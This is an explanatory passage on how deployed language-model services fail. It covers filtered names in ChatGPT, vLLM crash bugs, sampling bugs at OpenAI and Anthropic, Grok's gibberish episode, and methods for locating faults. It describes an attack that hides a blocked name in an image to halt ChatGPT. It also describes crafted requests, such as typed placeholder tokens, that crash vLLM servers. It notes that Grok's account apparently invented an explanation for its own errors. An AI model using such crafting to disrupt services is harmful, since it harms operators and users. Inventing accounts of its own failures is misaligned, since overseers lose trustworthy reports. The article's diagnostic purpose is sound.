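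OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and it removed the block. This does not explain why the other names were blocked, and OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about them. They were probably blocked because ChatGPT had made false claims about some of these people. It had said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, and it had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor. However, the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, caused no problems.

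The filter also gave outsiders a way to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who had overlooked the name would not have known why.

### A request that stops the server

Some requests can crash the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), a security advisory, describes such a bug in vLLM, a widely used inference engine. The bug affects models that accept pictures or videos as well as text. For these models, vLLM marks each picture's place in the prompt with a special placeholder token and stores the picture's dimensions in a separate list. Before the forward pass, it counts the placeholders and looks up the dimensions for each one, which it needs to number the token positions.

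A user can also type the text of a placeholder without attaching a picture. The affected versions of vLLM treat this text as a real placeholder and try to read the first entry of an empty list, which raises an error.

Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders*, which reproduces the full advisory, explains that anyone can trigger the bug with a single request, without logging in. The server returns an error, and in some installations the process running the model also shuts down until someone restarts it. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-44222*, the bug affected vLLM from version 0.6.1 until 0.20.0 fixed it.

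A short text can therefore crash an AI system, as in the stories, but this one does so because of its spelling. The failure happens before the model's layers process any of the text, so better training would not prevent it, but checking for an empty list would.

Other vLLM crashes have equally ordinary causes. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22773* describes how a one-pixel image could crash the whole server because the software produced tables of numbers with mismatched sizes. Red Hat (2026) reports that a request containing ready-made embeddings instead of text could also crash the server with certain models.

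Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* comes closest to a crash caused by a model's output. It concerns speculative decoding, which saves time by having a faster method propose several tokens for the main model to accept or reject. A crafted series of requests can make the software that handles the rejections return a token number outside the vocabulary, as if GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, had returned number 60,000. The process then crashes for every user. The model's forward pass could not produce such a number, because it assigns probabilities only to tokens in the vocabulary.

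An attacker needs far fewer requests to exploit such a bug than to overload a server with long replies, but an operator can stop the attack completely by installing the corrected version.

### When the arithmetic is wrong

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary requests with nonsense. One user quoted in The Daily Beast's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Went Completely Off the Rails for Hours* asked for a one-sentence summary of a paragraph and received an almost incomprehensible epic in Victorian style.

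OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the garbled text to an update meant to improve the service. The update introduced a bug in the step that chooses tokens. Inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations, gave wrong results on certain configurations of graphics processors. Seven minutes after announcing its investigation, OpenAI said it had identified the problem, and about seven and a half hours later it declared ChatGPT normal again.

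Even rare errors in this step can affect many replies. If the software picks a wrong token with probability ε each time, the chance that a reply of *n* tokens contains at least one wrong token is:

1 − (1 − ε)^*n*

The chance of at least one error in a 300-token reply is 26% if the error rate per token, ε, is 0.1%, and 95% if ε is 1%. A model can often continue sensibly after one odd word, but repeated errors leave it with less and less sensible text to build on.

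Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a more complicated case, in which three bugs overlapped in August and September 2025 and made some of Claude's replies worse.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests among its servers, which unintentionally sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the share reached 16%.

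The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A few people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others received code with obvious errors.

The third bug, which began with a rounding problem, could remove the most probable token from consideration. Claude computes probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which are precise to only two or three digits, but some steps of the software used 32-bit numbers. As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.401, which rounds to about 0.4004 in 16 bits. If one step records the highest probability as 0.401, and the next uses the rounded value but keeps only tokens that reach 0.401, it discards the most probable token.

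In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed the rounding error that caused this and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. The bug was in an approximate method that the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results when the software processed certain numbers of prompts together. Anthropic replaced it with a slightly slower exact method.

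Anthropic's regular tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Similar faults have occurred since. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 and found a bug in how the tool stored data for reuse. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding program, but Opus 4.6 did not.

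### Grok's word salad

No such explanation exists for what happened to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in August 2026. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* summarises a report by the news site TechCrunch. One user asked for a PDF and got a reply that included the words "two for planets can practical and often cheese". Another found that the source links in Grok's answers led to websites about reinforcement learning.

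TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* adds that the replies typically began sensibly and then became incoherent. The problem seemed to affect only the website, particularly a version called Grok Lite, not the mobile apps. Reloading the page or starting a new conversation helped most users. The reports stopped on the Friday of that week, and xAI never said which component had failed or how many people were affected. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) notes only that xAI said its services remained operational.

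The official Grok account on X called the problem a "rare temporary generation glitch". The chatbot writes the account's replies, but it has no evident way to inspect xAI's servers, and language models readily invent reasons for errors in their text. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) states that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug, but that summary is also AI-generated and may repeat what the Grok account wrote.

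The symptoms resemble those of ChatGPT in 2024, so a fault in the choice of tokens is plausible. A single wrong setting could also produce such text. If the right next token has a score of 15 and each of 50,000 unsuitable tokens has a score of 0, the right token has a probability of 98.5% at a temperature of 1 but only 3.5% at a temperature of 2. At the higher temperature, the model writes almost random words although its weights have not changed. A damaged copy of the model could have the same effect. The apps kept working, but that does not rule out a damaged copy, because they may have used a different copy or a different model.

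Like Grok, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had an unexplained fault that month. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reproduces a notice in which OpenAI confirmed that the model was sometimes returning incomplete or malformed replies. The problem lasted about ten hours, and the notice gives no cause.

### How to locate a fault

To find out which part of a system failed, an investigator can repeat the input, then run it on another server or service, and finally run the same weights with different software. The cases above give different results:

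| Fault | Same input again | Same or similar model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch token | Usually fails again | Fails wherever the same weights run |
| ChatGPT's blocked names | Failed consistently | Worked through the API |
| Placeholder without a picture | Fails again in affected versions | Works with a corrected version of vLLM |
| Anthropic's third bug | Sometimes worked, sometimes failed | Other companies' platforms were unaffected |
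| Grok's word salad | TechCrunch could not reproduce it | Mobile apps apparently worked |

Repeating the input is the easiest test, but the result can mislead. ChatGPT's filter caused failures as reliably as a glitch token does, although the model was working normally. A weakness in the model, on the other hand, may show up in only some replies, because most chatbots choose tokens partly at random.

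An investigator may also need to repeat a request many times. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's first bug did at the start, it takes 373 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 16%, 18 attempts are enough. But attempts by the same user may not be independent. Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up messages to the server that had handled the first one, so some users got bad replies repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Investigators should therefore start new conversations and, if possible, use several accounts.

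Claude is also available through Amazon and Google, and the second and third bugs did not affect either platform. Because the models were meant to be equivalent everywhere, this suggested that the fault was in Anthropic's own servers. Engineers also ran the code suspected of causing the third bug on ordinary processors, where it gave correct results, so the error depended on how the software ran on Google's TPU chips. The bug was hard to isolate because its behaviour changed even when the engineers switched on their debugging tools.

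The best test of whether the model is causing a failure is to run the same weights with independently written software. Anyone can do this with an open model, but only the developer and its partners can do it with Claude or Grok. If the same kind of failure occurs about equally often with both programs, that suggests the model is the cause, even if the replies differ in wording. However, the two programs could share a faulty component, such as the tokenizer.

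A faulty reply may also have come from a different model than the one the user chose. In August 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber wrote in the forum post *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed a bug that sent about 3% of certain GPT-5.6 requests to GPT-5.5-mini, a smaller model.

A single strange reply, even a genuine one, shows only that the whole system produced that text once. It does not show that the model assigned the text a high probability, since a faulty sampling step can choose words to which the model assigned almost none. Several strange replies in a row show little more if they all came through the same server.

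The content of a reply can sometimes provide stronger evidence. In 2023, ChatGPT recited thousands of characters from a website's terms of service. Random errors in choosing tokens could not have produced such a long exact match, so if the system had no way to look the text up, that one reply shows that the model had memorised it. Garbled text doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because a damaged model and a working model with a broken sampler can produce the same nonsense.
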